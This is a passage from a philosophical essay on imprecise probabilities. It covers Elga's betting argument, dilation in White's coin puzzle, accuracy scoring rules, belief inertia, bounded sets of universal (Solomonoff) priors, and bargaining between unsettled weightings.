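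The criticism is weaker against the memory rule. Someone who pays Omega acts against her present preferences, but the agent with gaps has no present preference between nothing and the plain bet, so she can follow the rule without giving up anything she now prefers. Elga may be right that breaking the rule wouldn't be irrational, since nothing the agent now cares about requires her to follow it. But following it lets her avoid the loss without adopting an exact prior.

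Demski has a more general objection to money pumps, which he extends to Dutch books, the sets of bets that guarantee a loss. If only results matter, he sees no reason to change one's actual decisions because of games that nobody is playing. He allows that the lost resource could be time, as when someone keeps switching between ice cream flavours and never gets any ice cream.

### Evidence that widens a credence

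In the toothpaste case, an agent starts with a range because she has little evidence. It seems stranger that she could start with an exact credence and end up with a range after learning something. This is called *dilation*, and the philosopher Roger White made it prominent with a puzzle about a coin.

Suppose you know nothing about a claim X, but White knows whether it is true. He writes "X" on one side of a fair coin and "not X" on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side. He paints over the coin's original markings so that you can't tell which side is heads. He tosses the coin in front of you, and it lands with "X" facing up. How confident should you be that it landed heads?

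If X is true, "X" is on the heads side, so the coin landed heads. If X is false, "X" is on the tails side, so it landed tails. Suppose your credence in X before the toss was x. There are two ways to see "X":

- X is true and the coin lands heads, which has probability x/2.
- X is false and the coin lands tails, which has probability (1 − x)/2.

Together these have probability 1/2, so

$$P(\text{heads} \mid \text{you see “X”}) = \frac{x/2}{1/2} = x$$

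and, by the same reasoning, your credence in heads after seeing "not X" should be 1 − x.

If your credence in X ranges from 0.1 to 0.9, every prior in your set gives heads exactly 1/2 before you look. After you see either "X" or "not X", your credence in heads ranges from 0.1 to 0.9.

White objects to this for two reasons. Since you know nothing about X, the word on the coin seems irrelevant to how it landed. The change in your credence also seems to violate the *reflection principle*, which requires your present credence to match the credence you expect to have later. You know that your credence in heads will range from 0.1 to 0.9 whichever word you see, so it seems you should already have that range.

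Joyce has defended dilation by treating the set of priors as a committee. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that a range of numbers leaves out part of the agent's state. A committee member with x = 0.9 moves to 0.9 on seeing "X" and to 0.1 on seeing "not X", while one with x = 0.1 does the reverse. The final range is the same in both cases, but the members' positions within it depend on which was seen. Each member also satisfies the reflection principle, because the average of x and 1 − x is 1/2.

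Every committee member except one with x = 1/2 should treat the word as evidence about the toss, but the members disagree about whether it supports heads or tails. Similarly, several people with exact but different credences in X who watched the toss together would agree about heads beforehand and disagree afterwards, though none of them had reasoned badly. Casey Hart and Michael Titelbaum add that learning an "if and only if" claim often has surprising effects even on exact credences, which may explain some of the puzzle's strangeness.

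Eva and Stern show in *Comparative Opinion Loss* that losing an opinion counts as rational under a substantially broader class of theories than those that use sets of priors.

This answers White's objections, but dilation also raises a practical problem. I. J. Good showed that free evidence never makes an agent worse off in expectation if she has an exact prior and maximises expected utility. Suppose you can take a bet that gains 2 if the coin landed heads and loses 1 if it landed tails. If you don't look at the coin, the bet is worth 0.5. If you look, it is worth between −0.7 and 1.7 whichever word you see, so under the worst-case rule you should refuse it. Since looking would lead you to give up a bet worth 0.5, you should pay up to 0.5 not to look, which is the cost that Elga mentions.

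The problem disappears if you choose a policy before looking. A policy of betting whichever word comes up is worth

$$\tfrac12(3x-1) + \tfrac12\bigl(3(1-x)-1\bigr) = 0.5$$

for every x. Never betting is worth 0, and betting on only one of the words is worth −0.35 in the worst case. The worst-case rule therefore favours always betting, and maximality rules out never betting. An agent who sticks to this policy has no reason to avoid looking, although her credence in heads still widens when she does.

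### Scoring credences for accuracy

The remaining argument uses scoring rules rather than bets. A *scoring rule* measures how far a credence is from the truth. The Brier score gives a credence of q a penalty of (1 − q)² if the claim is true and q² if it is false. If your credence is 0.3, you expect a penalty of 0.21 for reporting 0.3, 0.25 for reporting 0.5 and 0.37 for reporting 0.7. The Brier score is *strictly proper*, meaning that whatever your credence is, you expect the lowest penalty from reporting it exactly.

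Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2012), in *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities*, prove that no real-valued score for ranges of probabilities is strictly proper. So if we measure accuracy with a real number, we can't always give an agent with a range a strict incentive to report exactly that range.

Schoenfield (2017), in *The Accuracy and Rationality of Imprecise Credences*, uses this kind of result to argue against the view that some evidence requires a range of credences. In her example, all you know about a coin is that its chance of landing heads is between 0.05 and 0.95. Joyce holds that your credence should then cover that whole range. He also holds that rules of evidence matter only because they help us be accurate, and Schoenfield argues that these two views conflict.

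She measures accuracy from 0 to 1 and assumes that small changes in an exact credence make only small changes in its accuracy. She also assumes that no state made up of coherent probabilities is *dominated*, meaning that no other state is more accurate in one case and at least as accurate in every other. The proof has three steps.

1. Suppose the range has accuracy s if the coin lands heads. An exact credence has accuracy 0 in that case if it is 0, and accuracy 1 if it is 1. Accuracy changes smoothly in between, so some exact credence has accuracy s.
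2. That exact credence must also match the range if the coin lands tails. Otherwise one would dominate the other.
3. So there is an exact credence that is always just as accurate as the range, and an interest in accuracy can't require the range.

For example, let accuracy be 1 minus the Brier penalty. A credence of 0.5 then scores 0.75 whether the coin lands heads or tails. If the score treats heads and tails alike, the range from 0.05 to 0.95 also gets the same score either way. That score must be 0.75, because if it were lower, the credence of 0.5 would dominate the range, and if it were higher, the range would dominate 0.5. By the same reasoning, the range from 0.4 to 0.6 also scores 0.75.

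This shows only that accuracy doesn't require a range. A range could still be rational, since it is exactly as accurate as 0.5. Schoenfield thinks that even permitting a range causes trouble for people who put accuracy first, if they also want credences to match known chances. Part of the trouble is that if the wide range and 0.5 are always equally accurate, accuracy gives no reason to prefer 0.5 even for a coin you know to be fair.

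Equal accuracy has another odd consequence. Builes, Horowitz and Schoenfield argue in *Dilating and Contracting Arbitrarily* that standard accuracy-based approaches imply that it is rational to move back and forth between exact and imprecise credences without new evidence. They develop an alternative on which moving arbitrarily from an exact credence to a range is always irrational, but moving arbitrarily from a range to an exact credence can be rational. This gives some support to exact credences, but it doesn't show that an agent needs them, because it permits the move to an exact credence without requiring it.

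Defenders of ranges can reject the assumption that accuracy is a single number, as Joyce does. If an agent's opinion is indeterminate, its accuracy may be too. Schoenfield argues that this doesn't save the requirement to have a range, at least for anyone who thinks that all such requirements come from accuracy. Carr (2015), in *Chancy Accuracy and Imprecise Credence*, finds that accuracy favours imprecise credences only with some measures of accuracy and some decision rules.

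Ben Levinstein suggests that the impossibility results are a problem only for credences that are determinately imprecise. If it is indeterminate whether an agent's credence is 0.4 or 0.6, then it is also indeterminate which number's score is hers, and the range as a whole may not need a separate score.

*Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) considers a different task, in which an expert reports a set of probabilities to a decision-maker. The expert can't resolve the disagreements within the set without eliminating their own uncertainty, so the decision-maker has to tell the expert how she would resolve them. That information makes it possible to design scores that reward honest reports of a set. This solves the problem for experts who report to a decision-maker, but it doesn't determine which attitude is most accurate for a lone agent.

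One can also reject the premise that accuracy alone determines which beliefs are rational. Schoenfield accepts that her results leave this option open. An agent might keep a range because she thinks an exact number would be arbitrary, even if it would be just as accurate.

### If the weights are values

The accuracy argument does not apply to an agent's weights on worlds if those weights measure how much she cares about each world. A scoring rule compares a credence with the truth, but if the rainy world and the dry world both exist, there is no truth for a weight of 0.5 on the rainy world to be close to or far from. If the agent also has beliefs about which world she is in, those can still be more or less accurate.

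Dilation also matters less on Dai's account, because observation never changes the caring measure and so can't widen the weights. An agent who chooses a policy for White's coin therefore has no reason to avoid looking, even if she has several caring measures.

The complete-class theorem carries over easily to priors as measures of caring, because its proof doesn't assume that only one world is real. Demski points out that the theorem is about compromising between different preferences, and that one can replace the worlds with people. The result is then close to John Harsanyi's theorem about group decisions. If a decision can't be improved for anyone without harming someone else, it maximises a weighted sum of everyone's utilities. Demski adds that this gives each person some weight but doesn't make the weights fair. Likewise, the complete-class theorem doesn't determine which weights a caring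 agent should choose. It also assumes that she evaluates each world separately, so it doesn't cover someone who cares about inequality between worlds, as in Price's chocolate example.

Elga's bets and the money pumps still apply if priors measure how much an agent cares about each world. If she refuses both bets, the people in every world get nothing when they could each have had 5 units. She can see that this is a bad policy without any beliefs about which world is real. But the usual reply also applies. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Bradley and Steele argue that if Elga's argument worked, it would also show that no two goods are *incommensurable*, meaning that people can always rank two goods or find them exactly equal. That conclusion seems too strong. Someone torn between two careers may have no exact rate of exchange between them. When she faces a sequence of offers, it is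 sensible for her to avoid throwing away something good in both respects, and she can do that by choosing a policy and sticking to it.

Even if Elga is right that a rational agent must have exact weights, the arguments don't establish which weights she must have. An agent who gives H a weight of 0.3 will accept only bet A, and one who gives it 0.7 will accept only bet B. Both avoid the sure loss of $5, and neither has gaps that a trader could exploit. The Brier score doesn't favor either weight, because each agent expects a penalty of 0.21 for her own weight and 0.37 for the other's.

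## Which sets of universal priors are principled

An agent who sees no reason to prefer one universal machine could include the universal priors of all of them in her set. She would avoid an arbitrary choice, but she could never learn from past sunrises whether the sun will rise tomorrow.

### Using every machine

Let x be any finite record of observations. The k-zeros construction turns an ordinary machine U into another universal machine V, which gives U's prior a weight of 2⁻ᵏ and a favoured source the rest. Suppose the favoured source prints x, then a 1 with probability r or a 0 otherwise, and after that only zeros. Then

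$$M_V(x) = 2^{-k}M_U(x) + (1-2^{-k}), \qquad M_V(x1) = 2^{-k}M_U(x1) + (1-2^{-k})\,r$$

V's probability for a 1 after x is M_V(x1)/M_V(x). This is a weighted average of r and U's prediction, with a weight of at least 1 − 2⁻ᵏ on r. With k = 10, V's probability is therefore within 1/1,024 of r.

Since r can be any fraction and k can be as large as we like, the predictions in the set come arbitrarily close to every number from 0 to 1. They can't include every real number in that interval, because each machine has a finite description and there are more real numbers than finite descriptions. The argument holds for any x, so the range of predictions is as wide after ten million sunrises as after ten.

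Each prior in the set still converges on the truth, since V predicts exactly as U does once its favoured source has failed. But the set also contains a machine whose favoured source stops one day later, another whose source stops the day after that, and so on. So although each prior makes a limited number of bad predictions, no single limit holds for all of them.

Defenders of the universal prior tend to fix the machine first. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, grant that for a short string x, some machine predicts any given finite continuation. They argue that this matters only for short strings, and suggest putting all of our scientific knowledge in front of x to make it long. This helps an agent who has already chosen a machine, but not one who uses all of them, because even when x contains all of science, some machine still predicts any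 given finite continuation.

The expected value of the bet that gains 1 unit if the sun rises and loses 20 if it doesn't therefore ranges from almost −20 to almost 1 across this agent's priors, and maximality will always let her accept or refuse. Her priors do agree on some things. *Realism about the external world* (2026) counts a claim as a prediction of its theory only if it holds for every universal machine. One example is that after n ones in a row, the probability of another approaches 1 as n grows. That is true of every prior in the set, but it doesn't settle how confident the agent should be after any particular number of sunrises.

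### Belief inertia

Philosophers and statisticians know this problem as *belief inertia*, in which an agent's range of credences stays the same however much evidence she gets. *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues, 2009) reports that Peter Walley showed that an agent whose prior beliefs are maximally imprecise will have maximally imprecise beliefs after any data. Walley also gave a reason for starting with such beliefs: an agent who knows nothing shouldn't favour one outcome over another, and her probability for an event shouldn't depend on how finely she divides up the alternatives. Only a range from 0 to 1 satisfies both conditions.

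Walley proposed *near-ignorance* as a way out. In the best-known version, each prior acts like a memory of s imaginary days, on a fraction t of which the sun rose. All the priors share the same s, while t takes every value between 0 and 1. After n real sunrises in n days, the probability of another is

$$\frac{n + st}{n + s}$$

Before any data this equals t, so it could be anything between 0 and 1. With s = 1, ten sunrises narrow the range to between 10/11 and 1, and after twenty the bet is favourable under every prior in the set. The agent can learn because s limits how much weight a prior has relative to the data, but she has to choose s.

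Piatti and his co-authors found that this remedy can fail when observations are unreliable. If the agent learns about sunrises from a perfect instrument, a single reported sunrise rules out the hypothesis that the sun never rises. But suppose the instrument wrongly reports a sunrise on 1 percent of dark days. Some priors in the set give all the alternatives to that hypothesis a total probability of, say, 10⁻³⁰. If the sun never rises, ten false reports in a row have a probability of 10⁻²⁰, which is still ten billion times larger than 10⁻³⁰. Under these priors, all ten reports are therefore almost certainly errors. However many reports the agent receives, the set contains priors extreme enough to have this effect, so the lower end of the range stays at 0.

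Excluding priors that start with extreme predictions doesn't ensure that the remaining priors' predictions converge. Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, considers a coin of unknown bias and admits only priors whose initial probability of heads is inside some interval. He proves that after any sequence of tosses, their predictions still cover that whole interval. For example, if the interval is 0.4 to 0.6 and 900 of 1,000 tosses land heads, a prior equivalent to having already seen 98,000 tosses, 39,690 of them heads, moves only from 0.405 to 40,590/99,000, or 0.41.

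Vallinder then offers a set that he says does permit learning. It contains every prior whose numbers of imaginary heads and tails are within a factor m of each other. But this limits only a prior's initial prediction. With m = 1.5, the set contains the stubborn prior just described, and his own theorem applies to it. A limit on the total number of imaginary tosses would permit learning. If no prior has more than 100, then after 1,000 real tosses every prediction is within 0.1 of the observed frequency.

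Vallinder mainly argues against the view, which he finds in James Joyce's work, that an agent's set should contain every prior compatible with her evidence. An agent with no evidence would then have to include almost every prior, and Vallinder argues that she would end up with probabilities ranging from 0 to 1 for any claim her evidence doesn't logically settle. Joyce accepts this in the case of the coin, saying that someone who knows nothing about the bias also doesn't know how tosses should change her opinion. The agent who uses every machine is in the same position, because she includes them all on the grounds that nothing rules any out.

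One reply is to discard priors that gave the observed data too low a probability. Vallinder objects that the order in which evidence arrives could then matter, and that the set might end up empty. With universal priors, the rule also discards the wrong ones. If an ordinary machine gives ten sunrises a probability of 0.25, a threshold of 0.5 removes it, but keeps the machine rigged to predict ten sunrises and then darkness, which gave the same data a probability of more than 0.99. A reader of *Should you go with your best guess?* recommends a less strict rule by Joseph Halpern and Samantha Leung, which keeps every prior but gives more weight to those that predicted the evidence well. This rule also favors the rigged machines, because they predicted the evidence best.

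Moss (2020), in *Global Constraints on Imprecise Credences*, proposes solving the problem by constraining the set as a whole rather than each prior in it. Bradley argues that inertia doesn't arise for a large class of imprecise credences. Xu (2025), in *Belief inertia and awareness-evidence commutativity*, argues that if inertia does arise, it could also make an agent's beliefs depend on whether she thought of a new possibility before or after she got her evidence.

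### Machines near a reference machine

A limit on stubbornness has a natural counterpart for universal machines. Choose a reference machine R and a number c, and admit a machine only if R can imitate it after a prefix of at most c bits. There is one string of length 0, two of length 1, four of length 2 and so on, so the number of possible prefixes is at most

$$1 + 2 + 4 + \dots + 2^c = 2^{c+1} - 1$$

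Each prefix makes R behave like one particular machine, so c = 10 allows at most 2,047 machines. If a computable source generates the data, the predictions of every universal prior these machines define converge to the truth. Since there are finitely many of these priors, there is a time after which they are all close to the truth, so the agent's whole range of predictions converges to it.

This guarantee doesn't specify how long she has to wait. A very stubborn machine may have a short description in R, since "use the k-zeros construction with k equal to 2 to the power of a billion" is a short instruction. As c increases, the largest possible k grows faster than any function of c that an algorithm could compute.

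To get a time limit, she can also require each machine to be able to imitate R after at most d bits. Let d be 20, and suppose R's prior gives a weight of 2⁻¹⁰ to the world where the sun always rises. Every prior in the set then gives that world at least 2⁻³⁰, so its total log loss is at most 30 bits if the sun does always rise. A prior loses at least 1 bit on any morning when it gives the sunrise a probability of one half or less, so it can do this on at most 30 mornings. With 2,047 machines, there are at most 61,410 mornings, or about 168 years' worth, on which any prior in the set is that doubtful. (The true number is probably far smaller.)

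The second requirement isn't enough without the first. The k-zeros construction with k = 1 produces machines that can imitate R after a single bit, including one for every day on which the sun might stop rising. Each makes few mistakes, but because there are infinitely many of them, after any number of sunrises at least one still gives the next sunrise a probability below one half.

So an agent with the bounded set can learn, but she has to choose R and c (and d, if she wants the time limit). If c is 0, only R is left and she has a determinate prior again. As c grows without limit, the set grows to include every universal prior and she stops learning.

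The choice of R matters less than it did when the agent used only one machine. Suppose R and another machine R′ can each simulate the other using a prefix of b bits. Any machine within c bits of R is then within b + c bits of R′, because R′ can first simulate R and then use R's prefix. So the set of machines within c bits of R fits inside the set within b + c bits of R′, which fits inside the set within 2b + c bits of R. People who disagree about the reference machine can therefore include each other's priors by raising c. This works well if b is small, but b may be large if one of the machines is rigged.

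In practice, the agent may also be unable to tell which of the 2,047 prefixes belong in her set, because no algorithm can determine in general whether a machine is universal. She can't compute the priors either, and Neth (2022) argues in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that computable approximations to them may never converge. An agent who replaces each prior in the bounded set with an approximation therefore loses the guarantee that the range will close.

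### Averaging over machines

The agent could instead combine the priors into a weighted average:

$$\bar M(x) = \sum_i w_i\,M_{U_i}(x)$$

An agent who averages the priors of two universal machines with equal weights is still choosing the prior of a single machine. That machine reads one bit, then behaves like the first machine if the bit is 0 and like the second if it is 1. Its prior is exactly the average of the two, and it is universal because both of them are.

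Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, proves that a weighted average over all universal machines is itself a universal prior, provided every weight is positive and an algorithm can approximate the weights from below. Conversely, every universal prior is such an average for some choice of weights, so averaging doesn't narrow down the candidates. Young says the resulting prior depends on the weights just as Solomonoff's theory depends on the machine.

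The weights can matter a great deal. Suppose an ordinary machine assigns a probability of 0.25 to ten sunrises and, given those ten, 0.999 to an eleventh. The machine that favours world B, with k = 10, assigns 0.999 to ten sunrises and, given those ten, almost zero to an eleventh. If the two machines start with equal weights, their average gives the eleventh sunrise a probability of 0.20 after the first ten. If the ordinary machine starts with 99 percent of the weight, that probability is 0.96.

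Young wants to model learning from a collection of separate strings, not to remove this dependence. In his model, each string changes the weights on machines, and the order of the strings doesn't matter. If some computable source generates the strings independently, the average excess error per string shrinks to zero as the collection grows. But for an agent who faces a single history, the starting weights matter as much as the choice of machine did.

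She can't give all machines equal weight, because there are infinitely many. She could in the bounded set, but she would have to decide whether to count machines or prefixes, since several prefixes may lead to the same machine. DiGiovanni objects more generally to averaging over a set of priors. If it is indeterminate how to weigh the considerations for and against each prior, the weights will usually be indeterminate too. The agent may have a number she would give if forced to guess, but that doesn't make it her belief.

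### Is a set less arbitrary than a point?

DiGiovanni holds that the bounded set is less arbitrary than a single number, though it may seem to replace one arbitrary choice with two. A reply defending this view distinguishes two kinds of arbitrariness. An agent who settles on one exact prior favours some ways of weighing the evidence over others for no reason. If an agent's principles are vague and she gives her set exact boundaries so that she can calculate with it, she only makes an arbitrary choice about how to write those principles down.

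The edges of the set can still affect what she may do. The bet breaks even at a credence of 1/21, or about 4.8 percent, in darkness on day 11. If her credence ranges from 1 to 10 percent, maximality permits her to accept or refuse the bet. If the range ends at 4 percent, she has to accept. But moving an edge changes what she may do only when it crosses the break-even point, and she doesn't have to claim that a credence just outside the set is unreasonable while one just inside it is fine.

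The set must also be narrow enough for the agent to learn. The same reply suggests an imprecise version of Occam's razor, which penalises hypotheses such as "whatever made the sun rise every day changes tomorrow" without fixing the exact penalty. In the appendix, Clifton suggests basing such a razor on what theories claim about the world, such as how many kinds of fundamental things exist, rather than on the length of their descriptions in some language. An ideal agent might judge some theories clearly simpler than others but be unable to rank many pairs. She could then keep every universal prior that agrees with her clear judgments.

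However, a ranking alone doesn't restore learning. Suppose every prior in the set must give at least as much weight to the world where the sun always rises as to any world where it stops on a particular day. After ten sunrises, the probability that the sun stops on day 11 is then at most one half. But it can be close to one half, because some prior in the set splits almost all its weight equally between the world where the sun stops on day 11 and the world where it always rises. The ranking excludes the most extreme priors, but the probability of another sunrise still ranges from about one half to 1, even after a million sunrises.

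The penalty on a world where the sun stops has to grow with the day on which it stops. Suppose the world where it stops on day n can have at most 1/n² of the weight of the world where it never stops. After ten sunrises, the chance of darkness on day 11 is then at most 1/122, so every prior in the set favours the bet, and the range of probabilities keeps shrinking with further sunrises. But many other penalties would also work, so the agent needs a reason to think her judgments of simplicity are strong enough to support some penalty of this kind.

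One reader of the post objected that a prior's arbitrariness is unavoidable, because no learner can do well in every possible world. Someone granted this in reply but saw no reason not to reduce the arbitrariness. Another reader pointed out that Solomonoff's theory tells you to choose a language before you see any data, so nobody can pick one afterwards to suit the data. That is a fair defence of an agent who chooses one machine, but it doesn't help an agent who admits them all in advance, since her set already includes the machine that will suit the data.

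A third reader objected that trusting Occam's razor about the sunrise and trusting a hunch about some complicated question both rely on intuition, and he saw no non-arbitrary standard for accepting one and suspending judgment on the other. The reply was that there is no clean theory of where to draw this line, but that narrow but indeterminate credences strike the best balance among the principles endorsed there. The reader had also suggested treating the choice as an ethical one, since he minds arbitrariness less in what people care about than in what they believe.

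### Unknown weights and unsettled ones

If a prior measures how much an agent cares about each world, she can exclude a rigged machine because its weights don't match what she cares about. She can choose R because she likes its notion of simplicity, without claiming that anyone else should. But she may find that her caring doesn't single out one weighting either. Then it matters whether she has exact weights that she doesn't know yet, or whether there is no fact about what her weights are.

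In *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities*, Matolcsi expects to settle his weights only after long reflection, and he writes as if they were unknown. He treats his present intuitions as an approximation to the weights he would reach, and until he settles them he mostly tries to keep his options open.

He also says that there is no objective morality, so nothing outside him guarantees that reflection would lead to a single result. He expects it might include philosophy, talks with trusted AI advisers, changes to his own intelligence, raising children and trading with people whose intuitions are strong where his are weak. It would be surprising if every version of this process led to exactly the same weights. He might be able to predict which version he will go through, but predicting what he will come to care about doesn't establish what he cares about now. For example, even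 if a persuasive friend would probably convert him to some weighting, he may not hold that weighting yet.

An example shows why the difference matters. Suppose an agent has 1 unit of resources to divide between the people in worlds A and B, and each part of it does the same amount of good in either world. She is torn between a *sunny* weighting (0.9 for A, 0.1 for B) and a *dark* weighting (0.2 for A, 0.8 for B).

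If one of these is her true weighting and she thinks each equally likely, giving everything to A is worth 0.55 on average and giving everything to B is worth 0.45. If reflection would tell her which weighting is hers, she could give everything to the world it favors, for an average of 0.85. Reflection would gain her 0.30 over choosing A now, so she should be willing to give up to that much to wait.

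If there is no fact about her weights, she can't discover them by reflecting, though she may acquire some that way. Suppose reflection is equally likely to leave her with either weighting. Under the sunny weighting, waiting is worth 0.5, the average of 0.9 and 0.1, while giving everything to A now is worth 0.9. Under the dark weighting, waiting is also worth 0.5, but giving everything to A now is worth only 0.2. Waiting is better than giving everything to A now under only one of the weightings, so the case for putting off the decision is much weaker. Matolcsi's caution would then need some other support, such as the hope of learning more about the worlds themselves.

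### Unanimity, addition and bargaining

If the agent has to divide the resources while her weights are unsettled, she could act only where both weightings agree, add the weightings together, or look for a bargaining solution between them.

Unanimity gives her no guidance here, because moving resources from A to B is worse by the sunny weighting and better by the dark one. Adding the weightings always gives an answer, but it turns them into one determinate caring measure. With equal shares, A's weight is 0.55, so she gives everything to A. If the sunny weighting's share is 40 percent, A's weight falls to 0.48 and she gives everything to B. The answer depends on the shares she chooses, which is the same problem as averaging over machines.

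A bargain treats the weightings as if each had a delegate at a negotiation. A standard rule, due to John Nash, picks the agreement that maximises the product of the delegates' gains over what they would get without one. Let f be the share that goes to A. If there is no gain for anyone without an agreement, the rule maximises

$$(0.1 + 0.8f)(0.8 - 0.6f)$$

which gives f ≈ 0.60. If a coin toss would otherwise decide which delegate gets its way, each can expect 0.5 without a deal, and the only division that leaves neither worse off is an equal one.

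| Rule | Share for world A | What the agent has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | Anything from 0 to 100% | The set |
| Addition, equal shares | 100% | The set and the shares |
| Addition, 40% sunny and 60% dark | 0% | The set and the shares |
| Bargain, nothing without a deal | 60% | The set, the delegates and the fallback |
| Bargain, coin toss without a deal | 50% | The set, the delegates and the fallback |

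An agent who bargains behaves differently from one with a single caring measure. If resources became 10 percent more effective in world A, the 60 percent share would rise to about 63 percent. An agent with fixed weights on the two worlds would divide the resources only if both uses were equally good, and would then switch entirely to A after any improvement there. The bargain also stays the same if we multiply all of one weighting's values by a constant, which helps when nobody knows how to compare the strength of two ways of caring.

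Matolcsi first pictured his weightings as members of a "moral parliament" who negotiate and bet influence with each other on what he will observe. He replaced this with a simple sum because he couldn't find a case where the parliament added anything, though he asked readers for examples. The sum requires a definite weight for each distribution he cares about, and he assumes such weights exist even if he can only guess at them. If the weights are indeterminate, he has to choose them before he can form the sum, and a bargain may then be a reasonable alternative.

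However, bargaining brings back the problem of counting. If a second delegate with the dark weighting joins the negotiation, and no one gets anything without a deal, A's share falls from 60 to 36 percent. Duplicates don't affect unanimity. In a bounded set of machines, the reference machine determines how many near-copies of each weighting get a delegate, so the agent would have to decide which machines differ enough to count separately.
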